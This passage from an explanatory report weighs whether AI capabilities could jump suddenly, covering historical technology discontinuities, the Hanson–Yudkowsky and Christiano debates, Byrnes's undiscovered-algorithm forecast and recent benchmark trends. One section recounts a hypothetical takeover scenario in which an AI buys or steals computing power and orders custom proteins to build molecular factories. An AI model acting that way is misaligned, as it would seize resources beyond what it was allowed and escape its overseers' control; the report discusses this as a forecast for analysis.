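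Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), estimating that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest that it needs to be less than twice as strong. Much of this gap could come from the choice of survey. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Using 1.4 in place of Anthropic's fourfold figure gives about 2% a point, a seventh of the threshold. The loop would then need to be about seven times stronger, which is within Naam's range. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong.

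#### Signs of acceleration

Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress had sped up, and in September Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes a later study by METR, whose staff had extensive access to Anthropic. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A few days earlier, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

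METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check because, as Noahpinion points out, the study relies on Anthropic's internal measure of ability and on unpublished data. Hyperdimensional, whose author works for Anthropic's rival OpenAI, reports that some critics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR and the critics could both be right, since training runs use only part of a laboratory's computing power and the additional chips may have gone to experiments and AI agents.

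Many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after the study, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Even Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon.

Even a real doubling of speed would not prove that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a speedup from a self-sustaining loop with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is 0.8 and researchers make AI 10% better, the improved AI helps to add another 8%, then 6.4%, and so on, until the total gain is about 50%. Progress is much faster than without the loop, but the effect dies away. If the number is 1.1, the additions are 11%, then 12.1%, and they keep growing, although the two cases look much alike for the first few rounds.

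The number can therefore pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and this doesn't have to happen at a particular level of ability. To tell the two cases apart, METR or another outside group would have to check whether Anthropic's progress keeps speeding up when its staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

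## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

AI that improves itself in small steps could grow explosively without any discontinuity, but a discontinuity might happen anyway. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often to expect one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) examined a wide range of records, including the height of buildings, the speed of messages and the price of books.

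### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts measured each jump by extending the old trend, counting how many years of ordinary progress the new value represented, and subtracting the years that had actually passed. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units represent 100 years of progress, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years moderate and one of at least a hundred years large.

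Many technologies improve by a fixed percentage each year. The size of a jump in years is then the logarithm of the improvement over the trend divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If a new product is five times as good as the trend predicted, and such products had been improving by 10% a year, the jump is about 17 years. If they had been getting twice as good every year, the jump is about 2.3 years.

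| Growth before the jump | Years of progress in a fivefold leap | Leap needed for a 100-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 162 | 2.7-fold |
| 10% a year | 17 | about 14,000-fold |
| Doubling every year | 2.3 | about 10³⁰-fold |

Large jumps are therefore much easier to find in slow-moving fields. If AI software becomes three times as efficient every year, as one of Ho's estimates suggests, a sudden tenfold improvement would put it only about two years ahead of the trend. Companies and governments might be quite unprepared for such a jump, but it would be too small for AI Impacts to classify as even moderate.

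Many historical records are sparse or noisy, so a new value can be far from what the trend predicts without being very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust".

### The ten large jumps

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking people on Facebook and Quora, searching online for abrupt-looking graphs, and offering rewards. Discover Magazine put the rewards at between $50 and $500 for a strong example. The researchers chose measures for which they could find data, and ended up with 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. Of the 88 such jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the trends.

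| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
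| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

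Few of these jumps were inexplicable breakthroughs of the kind the objection describes. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces the jump in transatlantic crossing speed to gradual improvement in aircraft. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903. But a non-stop crossing required a range of some 1,600 miles, and early planes flew only hundreds of feet. By the time planes had the range, in 1919, they had also become much faster, and the first to cross non-stop averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The crossing record jumped because it reflected sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed all at once.

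The missile also had to cross a speed threshold, because it coasts for most of its flight and can reach the other side of an ocean only if it travels extremely fast. Rockets were improving more quickly than planes, and Grace argues that someone who watched both trends could have predicted the jump. Brain emulation might arrive suddenly for a similar reason.

Other jumps had more to do with what people wanted to build. The German army gave up accuracy and payload in the Paris Gun so that it could frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and such a gun may have been feasible long before anyone thought it worth making. The *Great Eastern*, which ran at a loss for years, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought building it was a good idea.

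Superconductors come closest to the sudden breakthrough described in the objection. Physicists took a theory from 1957 to mean that no material could conduct electricity without resistance above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related one did so above 90 kelvin. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

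Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those trends at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation, but if it holds, people who see a jump should expect more fast progress, though they can't count on it. Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a hundred years, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

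Important inventions also often arrived without a jump. AI Impacts found no jump in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin came into use. The clearest effect of the printing press was to speed up the growth of book production, which had been doubling every 104 years and began to double every 43.

### Nuclear weapons

Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its power, which is about one doubling every 500 years. The atomic bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, some 11 doublings more, which would have taken more than 5,500 years at the old rate. The fuller calculation in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, and other reasonable ways of drawing the old trend still give over 3,000.

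The cost of an explosion did not improve similarly. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate for an equal explosion cost about $5,600. Producing one more atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the development cost over the first nine bombs raises the figure to about $111,000. These estimates are rough, and they understate the cost of conventional bombs by counting only the explosive inside them. Even so, they are not evidence that the first nuclear weapons released energy more cheaply.

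*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares costs per death instead of per ton. It estimates that the wartime bombs were already competitive with firebombing, even including development costs, and that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950. The destructive power that one aircraft could carry jumped enormously in 1945, but the cost-effectiveness of a whole bombing campaign may have made a large improvement spread over several years.

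AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and find plenty of small ones. The nuclear case fits this explanation, but one case isn't enough to establish it.

People who expect a sudden leap in AI sometimes compare it to nuclear weapons. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that they are usually thinking of the chain reaction, in which a pile of nuclear fuel passes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. The 7,000-year jump in explosive power happened for a different reason: nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. The chain reaction may still be a good comparison for AI that improves itself, since both depend on whether each round produces more than the last, but the size of the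 jump in explosive power is not evidence for that comparison.

Physicists had been working out the steps to the atomic bomb for six years by August 1945, when a newspaper reader could fairly have called it sudden. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists mostly came to think such weapons plausible from about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent about 1% of a year's national output on them.

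### The Nimbus cipher

When Grace asked for exceptions to smooth progress, a participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggested Nimbus, a cipher that Alexis Machado proposed in September 2000. Its secret key has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. According to the participant, Machado believed that no attack would take less work than trying them all, but someone broke the cipher in less than a year.

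*Differential Cryptanalysis of Nimbus* (Furman, 2002) describes an attack on the Nimbus cipher that needs only 256 chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker picks and sees in encrypted form, and further work equivalent to about 1,024 encryptions. Nimbus scrambles each message in five rounds, each of which includes multiplication by a secret odd number. Cryptographers had considered multiplication a good defence against attackers who compare how pairs of related messages change. Furman found a particular difference between two messages that survives each round about half the time, so it survives all five about once in 32 attempts, compared with about once in 2⁶⁴ by chance. By checking which pairs kept the difference, an attacker can work backwards through the rounds and recover the numbers used in each.

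The attack on Nimbus reduced the work by a factor of 2¹¹⁸. If attackers had relied on computers that doubled in speed every two years, the same reduction would have taken 236 years. AI Impacts' method can't be used to measure this jump because there was no record of earlier attacks on Nimbus from which to extend a trend. The figure of 2¹²⁸ was only the designer's belief, and the cipher had been weak from the start.

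The cipher Nimbus shows that one person's insight can make an apparently impossible task easy. The participant added that this rarely happens to old ciphers. A few such insights may remain to be found in AI research if it resembles a new cipher, but if it resembles an old one, thousands of researchers have probably already found most of the easy ones.

### What past jumps suggest about AI

AI Impacts' figures support two very different base rates for large robust jumps. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, or about 3% over thirty years. But these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. The annual rate is low partly because some of the records include centuries in which little happened. If AI advances as far in a decade as other technologies did in several centuries, the 14% figure is the better guide.

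Both are probably too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound. Four of the ten events also come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic, so the sample is effectively smaller than ten. But the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. After the research, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common".

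The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of cases. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A score for one narrow skill is therefore more likely to jump than the overall usefulness of AI. The study's two measures of AI, in chess and image recognition, had no jumps of that size, but two measures are too few to support a firm conclusion.

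The size of a jump also depends on which curve forecasters extend. AI Impacts normally assumes that progress is linear or exponential, and on that assumption the *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve that pointed to infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate could likewise see nothing unusual in a result that surprises others. But extending such a curve too far can mislead, because on many measures about forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

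Intelligence also may not belong in the same class as ships, bridges and bombs. None of those technologies could design its own successor, but that difference is a reason to expect faster progress, not necessarily a sudden jump.

The Atlantic crossing may be the most useful comparison. An AI system might review contracts a thousand times faster than a lawyer but make too many mistakes for any firm to rely on it. If its error rate fell a little every year until firms could trust it, the time they need to review a contract would drop from days to minutes. No one can infer from the base rate how many such thresholds AI has yet to cross. But a firm tracking the error rate could foresee this one, much as Grace thinks an observer of rockets could have foreseen the missile.

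## Arguments for and against a sudden step in machine intelligence

Some people do expect AI to improve in roughly the way that the "magical Big Bang" objection ridicules, and they have tried to explain how it would happen. They often agree with their critics about what AI can do now. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks gradual development will keep the risks manageable, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The two agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about forecasts and causes, including how fast AI would become more capable. Present facts rarely settle disputes like this, so it helps to ask what later evidence would count against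 each argument.

### Small changes to an ape brain

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a sudden step is the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and, by his figure, share 95% of their genetic material, but only humans have been to the Moon. In a dialogue from his published debate with Hanson, a sceptic watching early evolution insists that whatever the ancestors of humans can do, chimpanzees will do 95% as well.

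Yudkowsky explains the gap as a cascade, in which each improvement leads to another. He guesses that understanding other apes' minds led to better self-knowledge and eventually to language. Language made politics possible, and the advantage of outwitting political rivals favoured still more intelligent brains. Natural selection could have worked at the same rate throughout. He admits that this is a guess based on a single case.

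In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) adds an argument based on the pace of human evolution. If each gain in intelligence took ten times as much evolution as the one before, *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, but it didn't. He calls this version incredibly oversimplified, but reaches roughly the same conclusion in a longer analysis. He also points out that people invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its inventions to improve itself in both ways.

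Hanson accepted that the first humans gained an enormous lead, but attributed it to the barrier between species. Chimpanzees could not acquire the genes behind a better brain, so the innovation spread only as humans spread. People have since copied one another's innovations, and Hanson asked what would stop this continuing. Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs traded improvements, no human could install a better algorithm in their own head. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach other AIs. Hanson's argument is a reason to doubt that one AI would get far ahead of other AIs, and Yudkowsky's is a reason to doubt that people would keep up, but neither shows whether AI abilities will increase suddenly.

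Christiano set out his view in a 2018 essay that revived some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones, and that he and Yudkowsky later debated, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his reply to the evolution argument for a sudden jump, under the name "changing selection pressures". Christiano argues that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it is unsurprising if simple changes would make them much better at all three.

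If runners who had never trained in water spent a year with a swimming coach, their swimming times would fall suddenly because their training had changed. That wouldn't show that swimming ability generally improves in leaps. AI developers, by contrast, have been selecting for useful intelligence all along. If Christiano is right, they should get moderately useful systems well before they get one that outdoes people at everything.

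*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason to distrust the precedent. Every animal's brain starts learning from scratch and takes billions of small learning steps before evolution makes one change to the design, and what the animal learned is lost when it dies. Progress was bound to leap once people could use culture to pass on what they had learned. Developers don't train AI this wastefully, and today's language models already have an enormous amount of human culture in their training data, so they can't repeat a leap that came from gaining access to culture.

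A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* says that simple changes that make a chimpanzee better at culture almost certainly exist, since humans evolved. But the commenter thinks the argument about apes leaves out the important question of whether AI researchers would overlook equally simple and powerful changes. Thousands of well-paid people are looking for such changes, so most probably won't go unnoticed for long.

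Christiano makes the stronger argument here, but his reply has a gap because developers can select only for abilities that they measure or that customers pay for. If they trained AI for years on hour-long tasks and only then began training it to manage year-long projects, its management skills might improve as abruptly as the runners' swimming. The evolution argument is therefore most plausible for abilities that developers have neglected.

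The argument supports a jump in ability, but it is weak evidence about how long the jump would take, because modern humans lived for well over a hundred thousand years before they built cities. The argument would be much weaker if AI became steadily more useful until it reached human level, with no stage at which a small design change multiplied a system's abilities.

### A few large insights or thousands of small ones

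In the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools for improving its own tools. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's historical example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few teams have understood so early what an important technology would become. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team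 much. He thinks most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He expects intelligence to resemble living things and industries, which progress through many small improvements, more than academic fields, which often reduce their subjects to simple essences. He also reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain, with no clear difference in its basic architecture.

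This view made Hanson sympathetic to Cyc, a project that tries to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand, such as that Bob works as an engineer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that Cyc has about 25 million such statements. Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat, had previously built a program called Eurisko. Hanson says Lenat concluded from it that "architecture is overrated" and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

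Yudkowsky thought the most important discoveries were insights that make a whole class of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. He imagined creatures that evolved the ability to add five, and later a separate ability to add six to odd numbers. Someone who studied them might conclude that arithmetic consists of many small skills, but a person who understands addition doesn't need a separate skill for each number. Yudkowsky was also unimpressed by the comparison with Engelbart because, he argued, inventions such as the computer mouse did not change their users' brains the way a larger prefrontal cortex would.

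Language models have since confirmed part of what Hanson and Yudkowsky each expected. They need a vast amount of knowledge, as Hanson thought, but they learn it from text by a fairly general method, so nobody had to type it in as a list of facts. This makes them closer to Yudkowsky's picture than Cyc is.

If AI progress depends mostly on a few large insights, it could include unexpected ideas and jumps in ability. Hanson's view that progress comes from thousands of small insights rules out large jumps but not surprises, since each insight can be unexpected. Researchers could test the two views by removing one improvement at a time from a leading AI system. If each removal makes the system only slightly worse, the system resembles Hanson's collection of tools. If a small laboratory overtook the industry with one new idea and little else, that would be strong evidence against his view.

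### The point at which improvement sustains itself

Yudkowsky thinks that Engelbart's tools did too little to speed up their own improvement. He uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942, as an analogy for an AI that does enough. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of further splits that each split causes, and the reaction sustains itself if *k* is at least one.

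On 2 December, the team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. The radiation rose and levelled off after each one, until Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the reading would keep climbing. Yudkowsky reports that it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Over those fourteen doublings the radiation grew about 16,000-fold, with *k* at only 1.0006.

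The growth was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, as the products of earlier splits broke down. Without these late neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away, so the delay limited how fast it could grow. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second rather than every two minutes.

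Delays could matter just as much for AI, because growth that depends on new chip factories is slower than growth through software alone. In Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario, AI can therefore reinvest its gains quickly, without new factories. In a milder scenario, which he attributes to Hanson, AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and economic growth speeds up slowly enough to give people some chance to react. In a third scenario, a million artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would, because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries.

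Yudkowsky points out three flaws in the comparison with a reactor. Neutrons are alike, but each improvement to an AI has to be new, because a programmer cannot apply the same one to the same line of code twice. Growth is therefore unlikely to follow such a regular curve. Fermi also understood uranium well enough to calculate that the reactor would pass the threshold between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Finally, unlike uranium in a reactor, an AI with goals of its own might find a way around an obstacle.

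The threshold argument supports a short takeoff more than a sudden jump. The neutron count in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes, but it rose smoothly, with each reading on his chart only slightly higher than the one before. Moving a control rod twelve inches was enough to cross the threshold, so the argument doesn't depend on an unexpected idea at that moment. It would be much weaker if AI systems did nearly all AI research on a fixed stock of chips and each round of improvement still took longer than the last.

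### Computers waiting for software

A stock of unused resources, called an overhang, could make AI that people design themselves arrive suddenly, just as it could with brain emulation. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg explored this in a 2010 paper on a "software-limited singularity", in which computers are fast enough long before anyone writes the right software.

If the first AI able to replace an engineer needs 1,000 chips, a developer that owns 100,000 chips can run 100 artificial engineers. If someone then finds a program that does the same work on one chip, the developer can run 100,000 of them the next day without buying hardware.

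In Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario, an AI buys or steals access to far more computing power than it started with. When it runs out of easy improvements, it orders custom proteins from laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories, which produce much faster processors. The first step is fairly plausible because there are spare computers to use. The later steps also assume that an intelligent program could achieve a great deal in chemistry without years of experiments.

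The main reason to expect a smaller overhang is that AI companies already spend enormous sums on chips and keep them busy. A company that uses its largest computers to try every promising method will probably reach a new ability while it is still very expensive, and then spend years making it cheaper. An overhang can make a software breakthrough much more powerful, but it does not explain why the breakthrough would be sudden.

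If such a breakthrough occurred, an overhang of computing power would increase the chance of both a jump in the amount of work AI can do and a short takeoff. This argument would be weak if the first systems to match human experts needed most of their developers' computing power and costs then fell gradually.

### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) comes closest to the prediction that the objector mocks. Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, does not think language models will ever become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different learning algorithm that works more like the brain, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows. Once such an algorithm does anything clearly relevant to human-level AI, he thinks superintelligence will follow within two years, and perhaps within the same week. His forecast doesn't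 involve emulation, because researchers would need to discover how brains learn without having to copy a particular brain.

Byrnes cites the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as evidence that the algorithm exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without any redesign of their brains. A person can also get much better at controlling an unfamiliar robot within hours, without an engineer adapting their brain. Byrnes expects a single AI design to be equally versatile, so each new use wouldn't need a separate research project.

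Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, with about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10²² operations. One of his readers estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000, and tens of thousands of people and organisations could afford to attempt it.

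#### Why nobody would see it coming

The most unusual part of Byrnes's argument is that people would see little sign of the step beforehand. He says language models became useful early because they learned to imitate human writing, which also limits how far they can go beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to develop its abilities without that shortcut, and investors and customers would ignore it until it could do something that language models cannot. He thinks any flaw that would keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing that.

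Byrnes estimates that by the time anyone was impressed by the AI, only zero to 30 person-years of research would remain. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which the same progress through language models takes millions of person-years. If researchers got stuck, they could turn to what he calls a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

His argument doesn't require AI to improve itself. He thinks Yudkowsky has overemphasized self-improvement, because an AI good enough at AI research to matter would already be good at nearly everything else. Self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

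Byrnes therefore expects all three kinds of suddenness: an unexpected idea, a jump in ability and a short takeoff. The objection that this relies on magic is only partly fair. He has reasons to believe the algorithm exists, but he cannot describe it, and he says that dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict one another. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely depend on a breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His examples of things people could have invented sooner include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

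#### Replies to Byrnes

The most detailed reply to Byrnes came from a reader who expects weaker versions of the new algorithm to come first. Developers would combine them with language models and run them on huge computers long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The reader expects that, more than a year before that, someone with a much larger cluster would train a system that could automate big parts of AI research. Progress might speed up considerably, but people would see it happening.

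The critic also doubts that a simple algorithm would be quick to perfect. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet today's systems took many years of research. Byrnes has since argued that much of that work arose because language models depend on huge amounts of data and computing power, and that it would not apply to brain-like AI. He may be right, but no measurements support his estimate of at most 30 person-years.

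A second critic returned to evolution, arguing that the brain probably contains many separate innovations because natural selection works by small steps, each of which usually has to be useful. If there were twenty, researchers might find a few, build something moderately intelligent or extremely expensive, and then spend years looking for the rest. Another reader replied that a machine copied from the brain may not work until the last piece is in place, which makes a sudden arrival plausible for brain emulation. This applies to Byrnes's forecast only to the extent that researchers copy the brain instead of designing their own system.

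Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go without human examples and, in his account, needed very little extra work to go from skilled to far beyond any human. His first critic points out that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and estimates that AlphaZero itself would need 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled player's level to a strongly superhuman one.

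In reply, Byrnes compared earlier Go programs to today's language models, and AlphaGo and its successors to the new algorithm. His critic pointed out that the earlier Go programs were already quite good, so the comparison implies that language models will automate a large share of human work before the new algorithm appears. That would conflict with Byrnes's central expectation that superintelligence will emerge in a world much like today's.

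Another critic questioned whether there is an undiscovered algorithm, citing the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Several different kinds of neural network now perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models, but not much better. The critic infers that they are all limited by the same bottleneck. The evidence supports this inference but doesn't settle it, since all of these designs came from the same research community and may lack the same thing.

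#### What would count against Byrnes

Byrnes predicted in 2025 that language models would never be able to found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would lose his main reason for expecting a new algorithm. He also predicted that they would remain ordinary research aids, like search engines and code editors. The second prediction already looks doubtful, given Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. The first has held so far, and Anthropic did not rate any of that work as free of human involvement.

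Byrnes's claims about the new algorithm are much harder to check. If a brain-like system stayed an expensive, mediocre product for five years, that would be strong evidence against a sudden takeoff. But we can learn very little from the absence of such a system, because he expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent.

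## What measured AI progress shows about jumps

There might be no sign of Byrnes's missing algorithm until shortly before it mattered. There is plenty of evidence about existing AI systems, because companies and outside groups test every major model. If AI improves continuously, scores on individual tests may shoot up at different times, but measures that combine many abilities should stay close to a trend line drawn from earlier results. A sudden step should make many unrelated measures depart from their trends at the same time.

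AI reached its present abilities without brain emulation, so the objector cannot say that emulation was necessary to get this far. But this does not show that a singularity will follow, because the methods that led from chatbots to coding agents could still level off, as Szabo and Naam expect.

### A broad index and a single test

Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index from more than three dozen tests, using at least four scores for each model. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

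The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Thirteen models set records between then and June 2026, and none was more than 1.7 points, or about six weeks of progress, above a straight line. Epoch fitted the line to those models, so they were bound to be fairly close to it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a better test. The line predicts a record of 165.3 on Astra's release date, with a 90% range from 162 to 171. Epoch's page on Astra lists its score as 167, again about six weeks ahead of the line. From GPT-5 to Astra, the record rose by nearly 16 points a year.

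Results on ARC-AGI-3 look very different. The test uses unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, recorded a best score of 0.50% in March 2026 and 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on its standard set-up, about double the July record, from a model that was slightly ahead of schedule on the index.

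Both results can be true because test scores do not rise in proportion to ability. When Epoch builds an index from individual questions, it estimates a model's chance of answering one correctly as

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

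Suppose ability rises by 14 points a year, and compare two hypothetical tests, both with a = 0.5. Every question on the narrow test has a difficulty of 160, while the difficulties on the broad test are spread evenly from 120 to 200.

| Months | Ability | Score on the narrow test | Score on the broad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 2% | 40% |
| 3.4 | 156 | 12% | 45% |
| 6.9 | 160 | 50% | 50% |
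| 10.3 | 164 | 88% | 55% |
| 13.7 | 168 | 98% | 60% |

Someone who saw only the narrow test would think AI had suddenly learned to do something, even though its ability rose at the same rate throughout.

ARC-AGI-3 roughly fits this pattern. If we treat its scores as success rates, which is only approximately right, 0.50% means one success for every 199 failures, and 62.7% means 1.7 successes for every failure. The odds of success rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, so they roughly tripled every month in both periods. Three scores are too few to show that progress was steady, and the 0.50% score is imprecise, but we don't need a sudden step to explain these results.

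The score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what it can remember. In the standard harness, a model carries forward the notes it saves. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9%, 37 points higher than it scored with the standard harness on the same day. That difference is larger than the 33-point gain from July's best model to Astra. A player who keeps forgetting the rules will struggle however clever they are, so scores in these games may jump once memory is good enough.

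Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra "a meaningful step change." He had good reason, since Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also saw it turn unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, with its own shorthand for planning moves. But these games are closed puzzles in which the same action always has the same result, and a jump in performance on them does not necessarily mean a jump in other abilities.

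A second broad index supports this reading. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave Astra the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released that week. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* describes Astra's overall performance as similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July. But performance changed a lot in some areas. On a test of factual knowledge, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra.

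### Whether reasoning models were a jump

The best recent candidate for a jump on broad measures came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of AI progress by fitting each curve to early results and checking how well it predicted the following six months. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On those three measures, the two lines predicted better than a curve that went to infinity at a finite date, like the explosive case of the growth equation discussed earlier.

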